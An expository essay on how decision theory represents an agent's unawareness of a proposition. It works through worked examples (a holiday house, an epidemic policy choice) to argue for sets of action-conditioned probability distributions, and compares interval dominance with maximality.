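# Representing unawareness of a possibility by a set of action-conditioned probability distributions

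## What is it to be unaware of a proposition, and why can one probability function not show it?

An agent is unaware of a proposition when it does not have the proposition in mind at all. It does not believe, disbelieve or wonder about the proposition, and has no attitude to its negation either. Computer scientists and economists have been building formal models of unawareness since the late 1980s, and philosophers have joined them. *Unawareness* (Schipper 2014), a survey of these models, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An agent who lacks conception may never have thought of an event, which is different from not knowing which event occurred. *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li 2007) gives the example of American insurers in the 1970s, most of whom were unaware that lead-based paint harmed people, and who later faced millions of dollars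 in compensation.

Unawareness is difficult to represent in the usual theory of rational choice, which describes an agent's beliefs with a single probability function. The function assigns a probability to every proposition in its domain, but a proposition the agent has not considered has no probability, though its truth may determine how the agent's actions turn out.

### States, probabilities and expected value

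A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as the claim that a certain house is near the sea. A state is a description of the world detailed enough to determine whether each proposition under discussion is true. We can therefore treat a proposition as the set of states in which it is true, which economists call an event. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and it depends on the agent's action and the actual state.

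A probability distribution divides a total of one among the states, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* sets out rules for an agent's degrees of belief in each member of an algebra, a collection of propositions that contains the negation of every member and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. A tautology gets probability one, a contradiction gets zero, and the disjunction of two propositions that cannot both be true gets the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation always sum to one.

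If *B* has a probability above zero, the conditional probability of *A* given *B* is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of *B*. An agent that learns only *B* should replace its old probabilities with those probabilities conditional on *B*. This rule is called conditionalisation. The expected value of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here, a Bayesian agent is one whose degrees of belief obey the probability rules, who revises them by conditionalisation, and who picks the action with the highest expected value.

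In an example from Cozic's *Probabilistic Unawareness* (2016), Pierre plans to rent a house for his holiday and cares whether it is within a kilometre of the sea and within a kilometre of a bar. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that he gives probability 0.60 to "sea and bar", 0.15 to "sea, no bar", 0.10 to "bar, no sea" and 0.15 to "neither". His probability that the house is near the sea is then 0.75. If he learns that it is, his probability that it is near a bar rises from 0.70 to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Suppose also that the house is worth 10 to him if it is near the sea and 2 if it is not, whether or not a bar is nearby. Its expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so he rents it rather than stay at home, which is worth 5 to him.

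### Four conditions Pierre could be in

An observer sees another relevant factor, which is whether there is an airport within a kilometre of the house. Pierre could be certain that there is one because he read about the runway in the brochure. He could be uncertain because he saw an airport on the map but couldn't tell how far away it was. He could give the airport probability zero because he checked that the region has none. Or he may never have considered the question.

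| Pierre's condition | "Is there an airport near the house?" | Probability of an airport | Probability of no airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Considered; answer yes | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | Considered; answer open | Between 0 and 1 | The remainder |
| Zero probability | Considered; answer no | 0 | 1 |
| Unawareness | Never considered | None | None |

The Pierre who never asks is unaware of the proposition rather than undecided about it. Elliott (2018) explains in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* that a person suspends judgement on a proposition after considering it and deciding that the evidence is too thin to go either way, which Pierre has not done.

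Pierre knows what an airport is, but some other unaware people in the literature lack the relevant concepts. Elliott's central character belongs to an isolated tribe and has no concept of a kangaroo, so he could not think about kangaroo habitats even if he tried. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. Pierre fails only to attend. The difference hardly matters for his choice of house, since a proposition he has overlooked plays no more part in his deliberation than one he could not grasp, but it does matter for some of the formal results below.

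Cozic represents the difference between the undecided Pierre and the unaware one by how finely their states are divided. Three yes-or-no factors yield eight states, which both the observer and the undecided Pierre have. The unaware Pierre has four, because any two states that differ only in the unconsidered proposition become one. For example, "sea, bar, airport" and "sea, bar, no airport" merge into "sea, bar". Cozic traces this method to the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived "small worlds" from larger ones by neglecting distinctions between states.

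Suppose that a house beside an airport is worth nothing to Pierre, with or without the sea. Pierre thinks each of his four states determines what he will get from the house, but from the observer's point of view none of them does, because each leaves open whether there is an airport. A fully aware agent considers every relevant proposition and has one probability distribution over all of them. If such an agent shares Pierre's tastes and his opinions about the sea and the bar, and gives the airport probability one half, independently of the rest, then the house has an expected value of 4 and the agent stays at home.

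Pierre's four probabilities don't show that he is unaware of the possibility of an airport, and his beliefs about the things he has considered contain no mistake. In the simplest case, which Li calls pure unawareness, the unaware agent's probability for each of its states equals the sum of the fully aware agent's probabilities for the finer states merged into it. For example, Pierre's 0.60 for "sea and bar" is the sum of 0.30 with an airport and 0.30 without.

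### Why unawareness is not zero probability

Several economic models have nonetheless treated unaware agents as assigning probability zero to whatever they overlook. According to Li, the reasoning is that an agent maximising expected value ignores what happens in events of probability zero, and an unaware agent cannot consider the events it overlooks, so the two kinds of agent may behave alike.

A single probability function cannot represent unawareness of a proposition by giving it probability zero. Someone who is unaware that an airport might be near is also unaware that an airport might not be near, because the question of whether one is near has not occurred to them. So being unaware of a proposition means being unaware of its negation too. But the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must sum to one, so giving zero to an airport being near means giving one to no airport being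 near.

In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini find symmetry appealing but not obviously essential to unawareness. The case against representing unawareness by zero probability doesn't depend on symmetry, though. Zero is itself a degree of belief, and Pierre would have to think of the airport before he could assign it probability zero. The standard logic of probabilistic belief includes an axiom that the agent believes every proposition at least to degree zero. Cozic drops this axiom and instead has the agent believe a proposition at least to degree zero exactly when it is aware of that proposition.

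It is harder to say whether the difference shows up in behaviour. An agent that gives the airport probability zero would gladly bet against it, whereas the unaware Pierre cannot bet either way. But, as Li points out, nobody can run this test, because offering Pierre the bet makes him aware. Some cases of unawareness also look much like zero probability. Li imagines Alex, who faces an urn of black, white and red balls but is unaware of the red ones. Alex asks what colour the drawn ball will be but is missing one possible answer, which Li calls partial unawareness. He will gladly bet that the ball is "black or white", just as he would if he gave red probability zero.

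A difference appears when Alex discovers the red balls. Suppose the three colours are equally common and he had been unable to tell red from black, so he gave black a probability of 2/3 and white 1/3. After the discovery he gives each colour 1/3, and the odds of black against white drop from two to one to even. He now turns down bets on black against white that he accepted before. An agent who had all three colours in mind but supposed that the ball was not red would have had even odds throughout. Li concludes that unawareness permits reversals of preference that ordinary conditioning rules out. She concedes that a modeller can always reproduce the behaviour with zero probabilities, by giving the agent two unrelated sets of states and moving it from one to the other, but such a model does not restrict how the earlier and later beliefs are related.

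A single probability function cannot represent Pierre's unawareness of the airport. If the airport is in the function's domain, the function assigns it a probability, but Pierre has no probability for it. If the airport is outside the domain, the function is the same one that would describe Pierre if airports made no difference to him.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

In the 1980s and 1990s, economists working on models of knowledge tried something like keeping the full set of states and marking on it which propositions the agent is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the attempt with a story about Sherlock Holmes. There are three possible states: a human intruder, who would make the dog bark; a canine intruder, which would make the cat howl; and no intruder. One night neither animal makes a sound. Holmes infers that nobody came, while Watson misses the significance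 of the silence and still considers all three states possible. Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so the model treats him as unaware of a human intruder. But the event that he is unaware of this consists of a single state, the one with no intruder, and Watson is aware of that event. He is therefore aware of his own unawareness of human intruders, which is absurd.

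The theorem shows that the trouble is general. A standard state-space model has one set of states, a knowledge operator that picks out for each event the states in which the agent knows it, and an unawareness operator that does the same for unawareness. Dekel and colleagues lay down three conditions on unawareness, and add one that most models of knowledge satisfy:

- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know the event, and does not know that it does not know it.
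- *KU introspection*: the agent never knows, of a specific event, that it is unaware of it. (It may still know that there is something or other it has not thought of. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, give such an agent "shadow propositions" as placeholders.)
- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- *Necessitation*: the agent knows whatever is true in every state.

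Together they imply that the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof is short enough to follow with Pierre. Suppose that in some state he is unaware of the airport. By AU introspection he is unaware of this unawareness. Plausibility, applied to the unawareness itself, then says that he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware. But by KU introspection he never knows that he is unaware, so the sentence "Pierre does not know that he is unaware of the airport" is true in every state. By necessitation he knows it. He would have to know this sentence and not know it, and so there is no such state. In symbols, with *U* for unawareness, *K* for knowledge, ¬ for "not", *E* for any event and Ω for the set of all states:

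*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅

Even without necessitation, an agent that is unaware of even one event knows nothing if its knowledge obeys monotonicity, meaning that whoever knows an event also knows every event it entails. Dekel and colleagues find a three-state model, without necessitation or monotonicity, in which the agent is unaware of some events and knows others. However, this agent fails to know trivial truths about things it is aware of. Requiring an agent that is aware of a proposition to know that the proposition implies itself rules out this model too, and an agent unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything.

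They attribute the clash to using each state as both the analyst's and the agent's description of a way the world might be. If the agent is unaware of the airport, the states in its mind should leave the airport out, so that the proposition is neither true nor false in them. A standard model does not allow such states.

Most later models allow for them. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, generalise the state space to represent unawareness among several agents. Schipper's survey illustrates the construction with the sale of a firm, where the owner has thought of a possible lawsuit and the buyer has thought of a possible innovation. One space of states describes both matters, two poorer spaces describe one each, and the poorest describes neither. Each party reasons within the space that its awareness allows. Cozic takes the same approach to degrees of belief.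 The full state "sea, bar, airport" projects onto a poorer state "sea, bar", and Pierre assigns probabilities to the poorer states. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, uses a single space of partial descriptions, some finer than others, and weakens the plausibility condition.

Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem does not justify its title, because it needs the conditions to hold in every state of the model, including states that are there only to describe what the agent considers possible. If the conditions hold just in the states that represent real situations, a standard model with three states can contain genuine unawareness. But they also prove that an agent in a standard model who is aware of anything is aware of everything, if awareness of a negation brings awareness of what it negates and awareness of a conjunction brings awareness of both parts.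 Any event is the same set of states as its conjunction with a tautology, so an agent aware of any event is aware of the tautology, and hence of the contradiction it negates. The contradiction is the same set as its conjunction with any event, so the agent is aware of every event. To avoid this result, Fritz and Lederman deny the assumption about conjunctions for some kinds of awareness, including attention. Rathke's 2023 preprint, *On the state-space model of unawareness*, revises necessitation instead.

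These repairs give a consistent account of what Pierre has left out, but none of them changes his calculation. Over the four states that remain, the house is still worth 8, whether or not there is an airport. For him to choose differently, the airport has to affect his beliefs without having a probability of its own, perhaps through a set of distributions instead of a single one.

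## How does one unconsidered proposition turn a single distribution into a set?

A set of distributions can show what Pierre has left out if its members differ only in whether the unconsidered proposition is true. *Ambiguity and Awareness*, by the economists Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), derives such a set from the beliefs of a fully aware agent. The paper starts from the everyday meaning of "ambiguous" as open to more than one reading. When Pierre thinks "sea and bar", an observer can read this as "sea, bar, airport" or as "sea, bar, no airport", and the two readings may come with different expectations.

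For one unconsidered proposition, the construction has four steps:

1. Start with the fully aware agent's joint distribution over all the relevant propositions.
2. Condition this distribution on the unconsidered proposition being true and, separately, on its being false.
3. Remove the proposition from the description of the states in both results. Each result already takes its truth value as given, so no further information disappears.
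4. Keep both distributions, and attach no probability to either.

The observer takes these steps, because Pierre would have to think of the airport to take any of them himself. The claim about Pierre is only that his beliefs look like the result. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in a draft of *Ambiguity and awareness*, make this point with an urn. The colour of the balls depends on two parameters, *i* and *j*, where *j* is 0 or 1. The agent is unaware of *j*'s role, so it cannot formulate a joint distribution over *i* and *j*, but it can entertain both of the distributions over *i* that the observer gets by setting *j* to 0 and to 1.

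An agent's *k* unconsidered propositions have 2^*k* combinations of truth values, so the construction gives at most 2^*k* distributions. It gives fewer when two combinations lead to the same distribution, or when a combination has probability zero and so leads to none.

### The epidemic example

Grant and colleagues apply the construction to a government facing a new epidemic. The policymaker can run a cheap campaign for hand-washing and other basic hygiene, or put the whole population into an expensive quarantine. She has considered whether the campaign will contain the disease (*q*) and whether voluntary compliance will be high (*p*₁), but not whether households are small (*p*₂). The campaign works better where households are small, but traditional societies with large families are more inclined to follow official instructions.

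A fully aware policymaker thinks the campaign is certain to succeed if people comply and households are small, has an even chance of succeeding if only one of these conditions holds, and is certain to fail if neither does. Her joint distribution over the eight states is as follows.

| | Small households (*p*₂) | Large households (not *p*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, campaign succeeds | 1/8 | 3/16 |
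| Compliance, campaign fails | 0 | 3/16 |
| No compliance, campaign succeeds | 1/6 | 0 |
| No compliance, campaign fails | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 11/24 | 13/24 |

To condition on small households, we divide each entry in the first column by the column's total, 11/24. For example, the entry for compliance and success becomes 1/8 ÷ 11/24 = 3/11. Dividing the second column by its total, 13/24, gives the distribution for large households. Dropping household size from the description then leaves two distributions over the four states that the unaware policymaker can distinguish.

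| State | Given small households | Given large households | Fully aware, household size merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, campaign succeeds | 3/11 | 9/26 | 5/16 |
| Compliance, campaign fails | 0 | 9/26 | 3/16 |
| No compliance, campaign succeeds | 4/11 | 0 | 1/6 |
| No compliance, campaign fails | 4/11 | 4/13 | 1/3 |
| Campaign succeeds (first and third rows) | 7/11 | 9/26 | 23/48 |

The campaign succeeds with probability 7/11 (about 0.64) if households are small and 9/26 (about 0.35) if they are large. The fully aware policymaker, who does not know the household size, assigns success a probability of 23/48 (about 0.48).

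The last column is the sum of the two columns of the joint table, which is how Li and Cozic would derive the unaware agent's beliefs from the fully aware agent's. The column is also the average of the two conditional distributions, with weights 11/24 and 13/24. The belief set contains the two distributions but not their weights.

Grant and colleagues suggest that a policymaker who has never thought about household size could get these distributions from randomised trials in other countries. Among populations with similar compliance, success rates differ between trials by more than chance would explain. In a country with small households, the campaign always succeeds with compliance and succeeds half the time without it. In a country with large households, it succeeds half the time with compliance and never without it. (A sentence in the paper swaps the two countries, but the figures make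 clear which is which.) The policymaker realises that the countries differ in some way that matters, but she doesn't know what it is.

The trials supply only part of each distribution, however, because they measure only how often the campaign succeeds *given* compliance. Grant and colleagues also suppose that she can give an unambiguous probability of compliance from what she knows about her population. This doesn't fit well with the two distributions, which put that probability at 3/11 and 9/13. If she instead used the overall figure of 1/2 and took only the success rates from the trials, the campaign would succeed with probability 3/4 or 1/4, a wider range than 7/11 to 9/26. But a fully aware policymaker who learned the household size would hold neither of those distributions. So the construction can make an agent's beliefs indefinite even about something it has good evidence on, if that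 thing is correlated with a proposition it hasn't considered.

More unconsidered propositions can push the members further apart. Suppose, to extend the example, that the policymaker has also never considered *p*₃, that the disease spreads mainly by touch. Let this have probability 1/2, independently of compliance and household size, and let it determine whether the campaign succeeds in the cases where it had an even chance. There are now four distributions:

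| | Spreads mainly by touch | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small households | 1 | 3/11 |
| Large households | 9/13 | 0 |

The entries are the campaign's probability of success, and they now run from 0 to 1. The fully aware policymaker still gives the campaign a 23/48 chance of success. The width of the belief set therefore depends on how much detail the observer includes in what the agent has missed. If some combinations of truth values guarantee success and others guarantee failure, the set puts no limit on the probability of success.

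### From states to outcomes

The distributions above are over states, but the policymaker needs to know how likely each outcome is if she runs the campaign and if she imposes the quarantine. In the model of Grant and colleagues, an action assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to every state. The probability of an outcome under an action is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which the action leads to it. If the action leads to a lottery in some state, that state's probability is multiplied by the lottery's chance of the outcome before it is added. Doing this for every action turns one distribution over states into one member of the belief set, an action-conditioned distribution that gives the probability of every outcome under each available action.

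In the epidemic example, an uncontrolled epidemic is worth 0, containing it by quarantine is worth 1/2, and containing it by the campaign is worth 1. The quarantine works if the government imposes it before cases reach a critical level. According to the policymaker's data, the chance of this is 4/5, regardless of household size.

| Member | Campaign contains the disease | Quarantine contains the disease | Expected value of campaign | Expected value of quarantine |
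|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small households | 7/11 | 4/5 | 7/11 | 2/5 |
| Large households | 9/26 | 4/5 | 9/26 | 2/5 |

The campaign has the higher expected value under the first distribution in the set, and the quarantine does under the second. By contrast, the fully aware policymaker prefers the campaign, at 23/48.

In the example of Pierre's holiday house, the fully aware agent treated the airport as independent of the sea and the bar, so conditioning on the airport leaves all four of Pierre's probabilities unchanged. The two conditional distributions over his four states are identical, and the set has only one member. The airport affects what the house is worth to him but not whether it is near the sea. Grant and colleagues exclude such cases from their model by allowing an agent only actions whose outcomes are determined by propositions it has considered. On their account, ambiguity arises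 because the probabilities of the considered states depend on something the agent has missed, not because one considered state could lead to several outcomes.

The remedy is to count the outcome itself among the considered propositions, as *q* is in the epidemic example. Pierre can consider whether the house will be worth 10, 2 or nothing to him, even if he can't think why it would be worth nothing. With no airport, renting brings him 10 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25, for an expected value of 8. With an airport, it brings him nothing for certain. Staying at home is worth 5 under both distributions. The set now reflects the airport's effect on his choice, even though neither distribution includes a proposition about an airport. The single distribution over his four states could not reflect that effect.

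### The representation theorem

Grant and colleagues also prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms has beliefs of this form. For simplicity, they assume only two final outcomes, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, so an action amounts to a chance of the good outcome in each state.

The first five axioms come from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who in 2004 studied how people choose when they lack definite probabilities.

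- *Completeness and transitivity*: the agent can rank any two actions that it is able to describe, and if it ranks one above a second and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third.
- *Continuity*: if one action is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second and another mixture is worse.
- *Certainty independence*: the ranking of two actions stays the same if we mix both, in the same proportion, with an option that offers the same chance of the good outcome in every state.
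- *Monotonicity*: an action that gives at least as good a chance in every state is at least as good.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the agent is not indifferent between all actions.

A fully aware agent must also satisfy ordinary independence, which means its ranking of two actions stays the same when both are mixed with *any* third action. It then ranks actions by their expected value under a single probability distribution. So in this model, only partial awareness can make an agent depart from expected value.

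The unaware policymaker may violate ordinary independence because she can hedge. Suppose she judges actions by their worst expected value across the two members of the set. She prefers a lottery with a 2/5 chance of the good outcome to a bet that the campaign will succeed, which is worth 9/26 at worst. Now suppose someone will toss a coin and, if it lands tails, replace whichever option she chose with a bet that the campaign will *fail*. Her bet on success becomes a sure 1/2 chance, because she wins on one side of the coin whether the campaign succeeds or fails. The lottery becomes worth 21/55 at worst, or about 0.38, so she now prefers the option that started as a bet on success. Certainty independence permits this reversal because a bet on failure does not offer the same chance in every state.

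An agent *unambiguously* prefers one action to another if its preference survives mixing with every third action in every proportion. Ghirardato and co-authors had shown that exactly one closed convex set of distributions matches these preferences. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains its own boundary. The agent unambiguously prefers one action to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected value under every distribution in the set. (Preference here includes indifference.)

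These five axioms do not explain why the set contains the distributions it does. Grant and colleagues explain this with a sixth axiom, Unanimity. Under this axiom, the unaware agent unambiguously prefers one action to another if and only if the fully aware agent would prefer it given every possible combination of truth values of the unconsidered propositions. For example, the unaware policymaker unambiguously prefers the campaign to a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the good outcome, because 1/3 is below both 7/11 and 9/26. She has no unambiguous preference between the campaign and a lottery with a 2/5 chance, because 2/5 lies between 9/26 and 7/11.

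The result follows in a few steps. By Unanimity, the agent unambiguously prefers one action to another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under each conditional distribution. The expected value under a weighted average of distributions is the same weighted average of their expected values. A comparison that holds under every conditional distribution therefore also holds under every average of them. So the convex hull, meaning the set enlarged by every weighted average of its members, matches the agent's unambiguous preferences. Since only one closed convex set can do this, it must be the convex hull of the conditional distributions. In symbols, with π\* for the fully aware distribution, *u* for a combination of truth values of the unconsidered propositions, and Π for the set that represents the agent's unambiguous preferences:

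Π = convex hull of { π\*( · | *u* ) : every combination *u* }

In the epidemic example, the convex hull contains distributions with every probability of success from 9/26 to 7/11. Adding these averages to the two original distributions doesn't change the agent's unambiguous preferences, so those preferences can't show whether the agent has only the original two in mind or the averages as well. Adding them does matter for some other rules, including those that depend on whether an action is best under at least one distribution.

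Grant and colleagues also justify including the averages on the grounds that most countries have some small households and some large ones. This makes sense if *p*₂ describes a single household, since a country can have any proportion of small households. But if *p*₂ is a claim about the whole country, it is either true or false, and there is no third possibility for the averages to represent.

An agent's distributions are *coherent* when they equal the conditional probabilities the agent would have if it were aware of the missing propositions. The policymaker can't describe household size, but her beliefs about compliance and the campaign are the ones she would hold for each household size if she could describe it. The full theorem extends this to an agent that learns facts and becomes aware of propositions over time. Under further axioms, a single fully aware distribution determines the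 agent's set at every stage. Coherence is therefore testable in principle, because once the agent is fully aware, an experimenter can elicit its distribution and calculate which sets it should have had earlier.

Unanimity is the assumption most open to doubt. Grant and colleagues compare it to the sure-thing principle, the idea that someone who would prefer an action whatever the answer to some question should prefer it before knowing the answer. This supports one direction of the axiom. The other requires the agent to have no unambiguous preference whenever some truth value of an unconsidered proposition would reverse its ranking. They defend this by arguing that representative and accurate evidence would reflect the reversal even if the agent did not know its cause. That is plausible for a policymaker with trials from both kinds of country. But if every trial so far took place where households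 are small, she would have no reason to hesitate, and her beliefs would not be coherent in their sense.

### A shorter argument for the same set

Afonso (2026), in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, argues for the representation without using axioms about preference. The post was an entry for the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), in which contributors responded to Anthony DiGiovanni's series of posts on unawareness and altruism. Afonso takes from that series the idea that an agent's beliefs form a set of action-conditioned distributions, then argues that no decision procedure for such sets can satisfy three reasonable-looking principles at once.

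Suppose that being unaware of a "bit", a question with two possible answers, means that either answer may be right but assigning them probabilities would be meaningless. If we knew the answer, we could combine it with our other data and perform Bayesian inference as usual. The two possible answers would therefore give us two distributions over states of the world, each of which gives a probability for every outcome given every action. Because we have no probability for the bit, we keep both distributions as a set.

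Afonso's two distributions correspond to the two columns of conditional probabilities in the epidemic example, but the argument needs fewer assumptions than Grant and colleagues make. Their fully aware policymaker gives small households a probability of 11/24. If she gave them 1/100 instead and kept the same conditional probabilities, the probability that the campaign succeeds would fall from 23/48 to about 0.35, but the belief set would be the same. The set doesn't depend on the probability of the unconsidered proposition, so Afonso doesn't need one.

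Afonso's argument still requires the rest of the fully aware distribution, so there must be one correct distribution over everything else given that the bit is true. A policymaker who learned that households were small might still be unable to say how likely people were to comply, in which case knowing the bit's value would still leave a set of distributions. Afonso also concedes at the end that it may not make sense to be unaware of a bit. Someone who reasons that a particular bit could be true or false is already considering it, so the argument is easier to understand as an observer's description of the agent than as the agent's own reasoning.

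### The comparison with an omitted variable

Statisticians face a similar problem when their data leave out a variable that affects the result. They know that such an omission can make an estimate unreliable, but often don't know which variable is missing. Grant and colleagues describe this as an example of "awareness of unawareness".

Grant and colleagues compare three ways of modelling a yes-or-no result, such as whether the campaign succeeds, that depends on another yes-or-no variable, such as whether households are small. If the statistician can observe household size, she includes it in the model as an ordinary variable. If she knows that it matters but can't observe it, she can estimate the probability that households are small in each case and use it to average the two possible models, which gives a mixture model. In the third approach, she fits one model that assumes small households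 and another that assumes large ones, and keeps both, so success has a range of probabilities. Grant and colleagues take this third approach to correspond to unawareness.

In the epidemic example, leaving out household size makes compliance look less effective than it is. Compliance raises the campaign's chance of success by one half in both kinds of country, from 1/2 to 1 where households are small and from 0 to 1/2 where they are not. Suppose a statistician pools data that match the joint distribution and leaves out household size. The campaign succeeds in 5/8 of the cases with compliance and 1/3 of those without it, so compliance appears to raise the chance of success by only 7/24, or about 0.29. The estimate is too low because only a quarter of the compliant cases have small households, compared with two thirds of the others.

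But this statistician gets one wrong estimate rather than two conditional ones, because omitting a variable from pooled data merges the states, as in the last column of the earlier table. To fit two models, she would need data that separate the two kinds of household, or she would have to think of household size and assume each value in turn. In the epidemic example, the data are already separated by household size because the trials took place in countries that happen to differ in it. If each country had a mixture of small and large households, the trials would produce distributions between the two conditional ones, and the policymaker's set would be narrower than the coherent set.

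### The fully aware distribution in the background

The construction requires a fully aware distribution to condition on. Someone has to specify a finite list of relevant propositions and how the ones the agent has considered depend on the ones it hasn't. In their general model, Grant and colleagues assume that the fully aware agent gives every state a probability above zero, so that it can condition on any combination of truth values. They also give the agent the same utilities at every level of awareness.

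The agent's states must be coarser versions of the fully aware agent's states and together cover all of them. Pierre satisfies this condition, since each of his four states covers a case with an airport and a case without one. Li's Alex does not, since he has never thought of the red balls in the urn. Grant and colleagues distinguish the unawareness they model from cases like his, in which the agent disregards some possible states or implicitly takes some possibly true propositions to be false. Such an agent can be surprised by something that none of its states allowed for, and conditioning on truth values does not represent its position.

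Even where the conditions hold, it is odd that an agent's beliefs should fit a distribution the agent could not formulate. Grant and colleagues quote the economist Dietrich on a similar difficulty in his own model of changing awareness. He asks why an agent who can evaluate things objectively should fail to come up with the objective states, outcomes and actions. He answers that he offers such an agent as a benchmark from which less classical models can depart, not as a realistic description. Grant and colleagues likewise let beliefs under full awareness determine beliefs at every lower level, and they consider such constraints interesting for problems of inference, such as those with unobserved variables. An observer who knows about household size and has the trial data can calculate the policymaker's two distributions, but no one can begin such a calculation for a proposition that nobody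 has thought of yet.

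## Why must each distribution cover all the actions at once?

Each member of the policymaker's belief set gives both the campaign's and the quarantine's chance of containing the disease. She could instead keep a separate list of chances for each action, with 7/11 and 9/26 for the campaign and 4/5 for the quarantine. She would lose nothing in this example, because the quarantine has the same chance under both members. But if household size affects two or more of her actions, separate lists don't show which chances belong to the same member. Afonso draws this distinction in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, and the paper's argument depends on it.

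### Two cases with the same separate sets

Suppose the policymaker must choose between two campaigns, A and B, and household size affects how well each works. In the first case, both campaigns use the radio and A also uses posters, so both work better where households are small. In the second case, B works through the heads of large families, so it does better where households are large. The table gives illustrative chances of containing the disease.

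| | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small households | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Large households | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first case, A is better by 0.1 whatever the household size. In the second, A is better by 0.8 if households are small, and B is better by 0.6 if they are large. A's separate set is {0.9, 0.2} and B's is {0.8, 0.1} in both cases, so someone who has only the separate sets can't tell which case she is in.

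A's two values and B's two values can form four pairs, and seven different sets of those pairs include every value at least once. Ten actions with two possible results each have 1,024 combinations of results, and a belief set with two members contains only two of them.

The two cases also differ if she tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. The coin is independent of household size, so under each member the chance of success is the average of A's chance and B's chance. In the first case, this is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 if households are small and (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 if they are large. In the second, it is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 if they are small and (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 if they are large. Tossing the coin therefore gives her an even chance in the second case, though neither campaign does on its own. From the separate sets, she could work out only that the chance is 0.85, 0.5 or 0.15.

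### What interval dominance misses

Interval dominance uses only the separate ranges. It rules out an option whose highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option. With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, as before, A's expected value runs from 0.2 to 0.9 and B's from 0.1 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both campaigns in both cases, even though B is worse in the first case whatever the household size. Maximality, which compares the options under one member at a time, rules out B in the first case and keeps both in the second.

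*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first has an expected value between 1.12 and 2.80, and the second between about 0.93 and 2.78, so the ranges almost coincide. But the first bet's expected value is always higher, by 0.3 − 0.4*h*, where *h* is the probability of heads. The full example has six options. Interval dominance removes one of them, and maximality removes that one and the second bet.

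The only mistake interval dominance can make is to keep an option that maximality would remove. If one option's lowest value is above another's highest, the first must be better under every distribution in the set, so maximality would remove the second as well. Interval dominance also takes less computation. Troffaes points out that *n* options require 2*n* bounds, whereas maximality requires *n*² − *n* comparisons. For ten options, that is 20 bounds versus 90 comparisons. He therefore suggests using interval dominance first to remove some options quickly, then applying a stricter rule to the rest.

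*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) describes a further problem with interval dominance. One option can interval-dominate another but stop doing so when the agent combines both with the same further gamble. Suppose both members of the set give one option a 0.5 chance of success and another 0.4. Now suppose a coin will be tossed and, on tails, the agent gets a bet that households are small instead of the option it chose. The bet's chance of winning is 0 under one member and 1 under the other, so the first option's chance of success now runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.7. The first option no longer interval-dominates the second because the ranges overlap, although it is still better by 0.05 under both members. Maximality doesn't have this problem, because the bet adds the same amount to both options under each member.

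For the same reason, an analyst who reports only one interval of expected values per option leaves out information the reader needs. "A: 0.2 to 0.9; B: 0.1 to 0.8" describes both cases. Reporting an interval for the *difference* between A and B would help, because the difference is exactly 0.1 in the first case and runs from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

Even the differences aren't always enough. In the second case, suppose a third option, C, succeeds with probability 0.45 under both members. Compared with C, A is between 0.25 worse and 0.45 better, and B is between 0.35 worse and 0.35 better. From these intervals alone, a coin toss between A and B could be anything from 0.3 worse than C to 0.4 better. Under both members, though, it is exactly 0.05 better. To compare every option and every mixture of options, the analyst has to report the results member by member, as in the table above.

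### Rectangular sets in robust planning

Planning under uncertainty involves a similar choice between joint and separate sets. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The probability of each new situation depends on the current situation and the action. In a robust MDP, the agent has only a set of candidates for these transition probabilities, and it looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest worst-case return. Each candidate covers every action in every situation, so it is like an action-conditioned distribution for a series of choices.

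*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains two simplifying assumptions about the set. A set is *sa-rectangular* (for "state" and "action") if we can choose the transition probabilities independently for each action in each situation and the result is always a candidate in the set. The worst case for A then puts no limit on the worst case for B, as if the policymaker had all four pairs in her belief set. A set is *s-rectangular* if we can choose independently for each situation, but the actions within a situation may still be linked.

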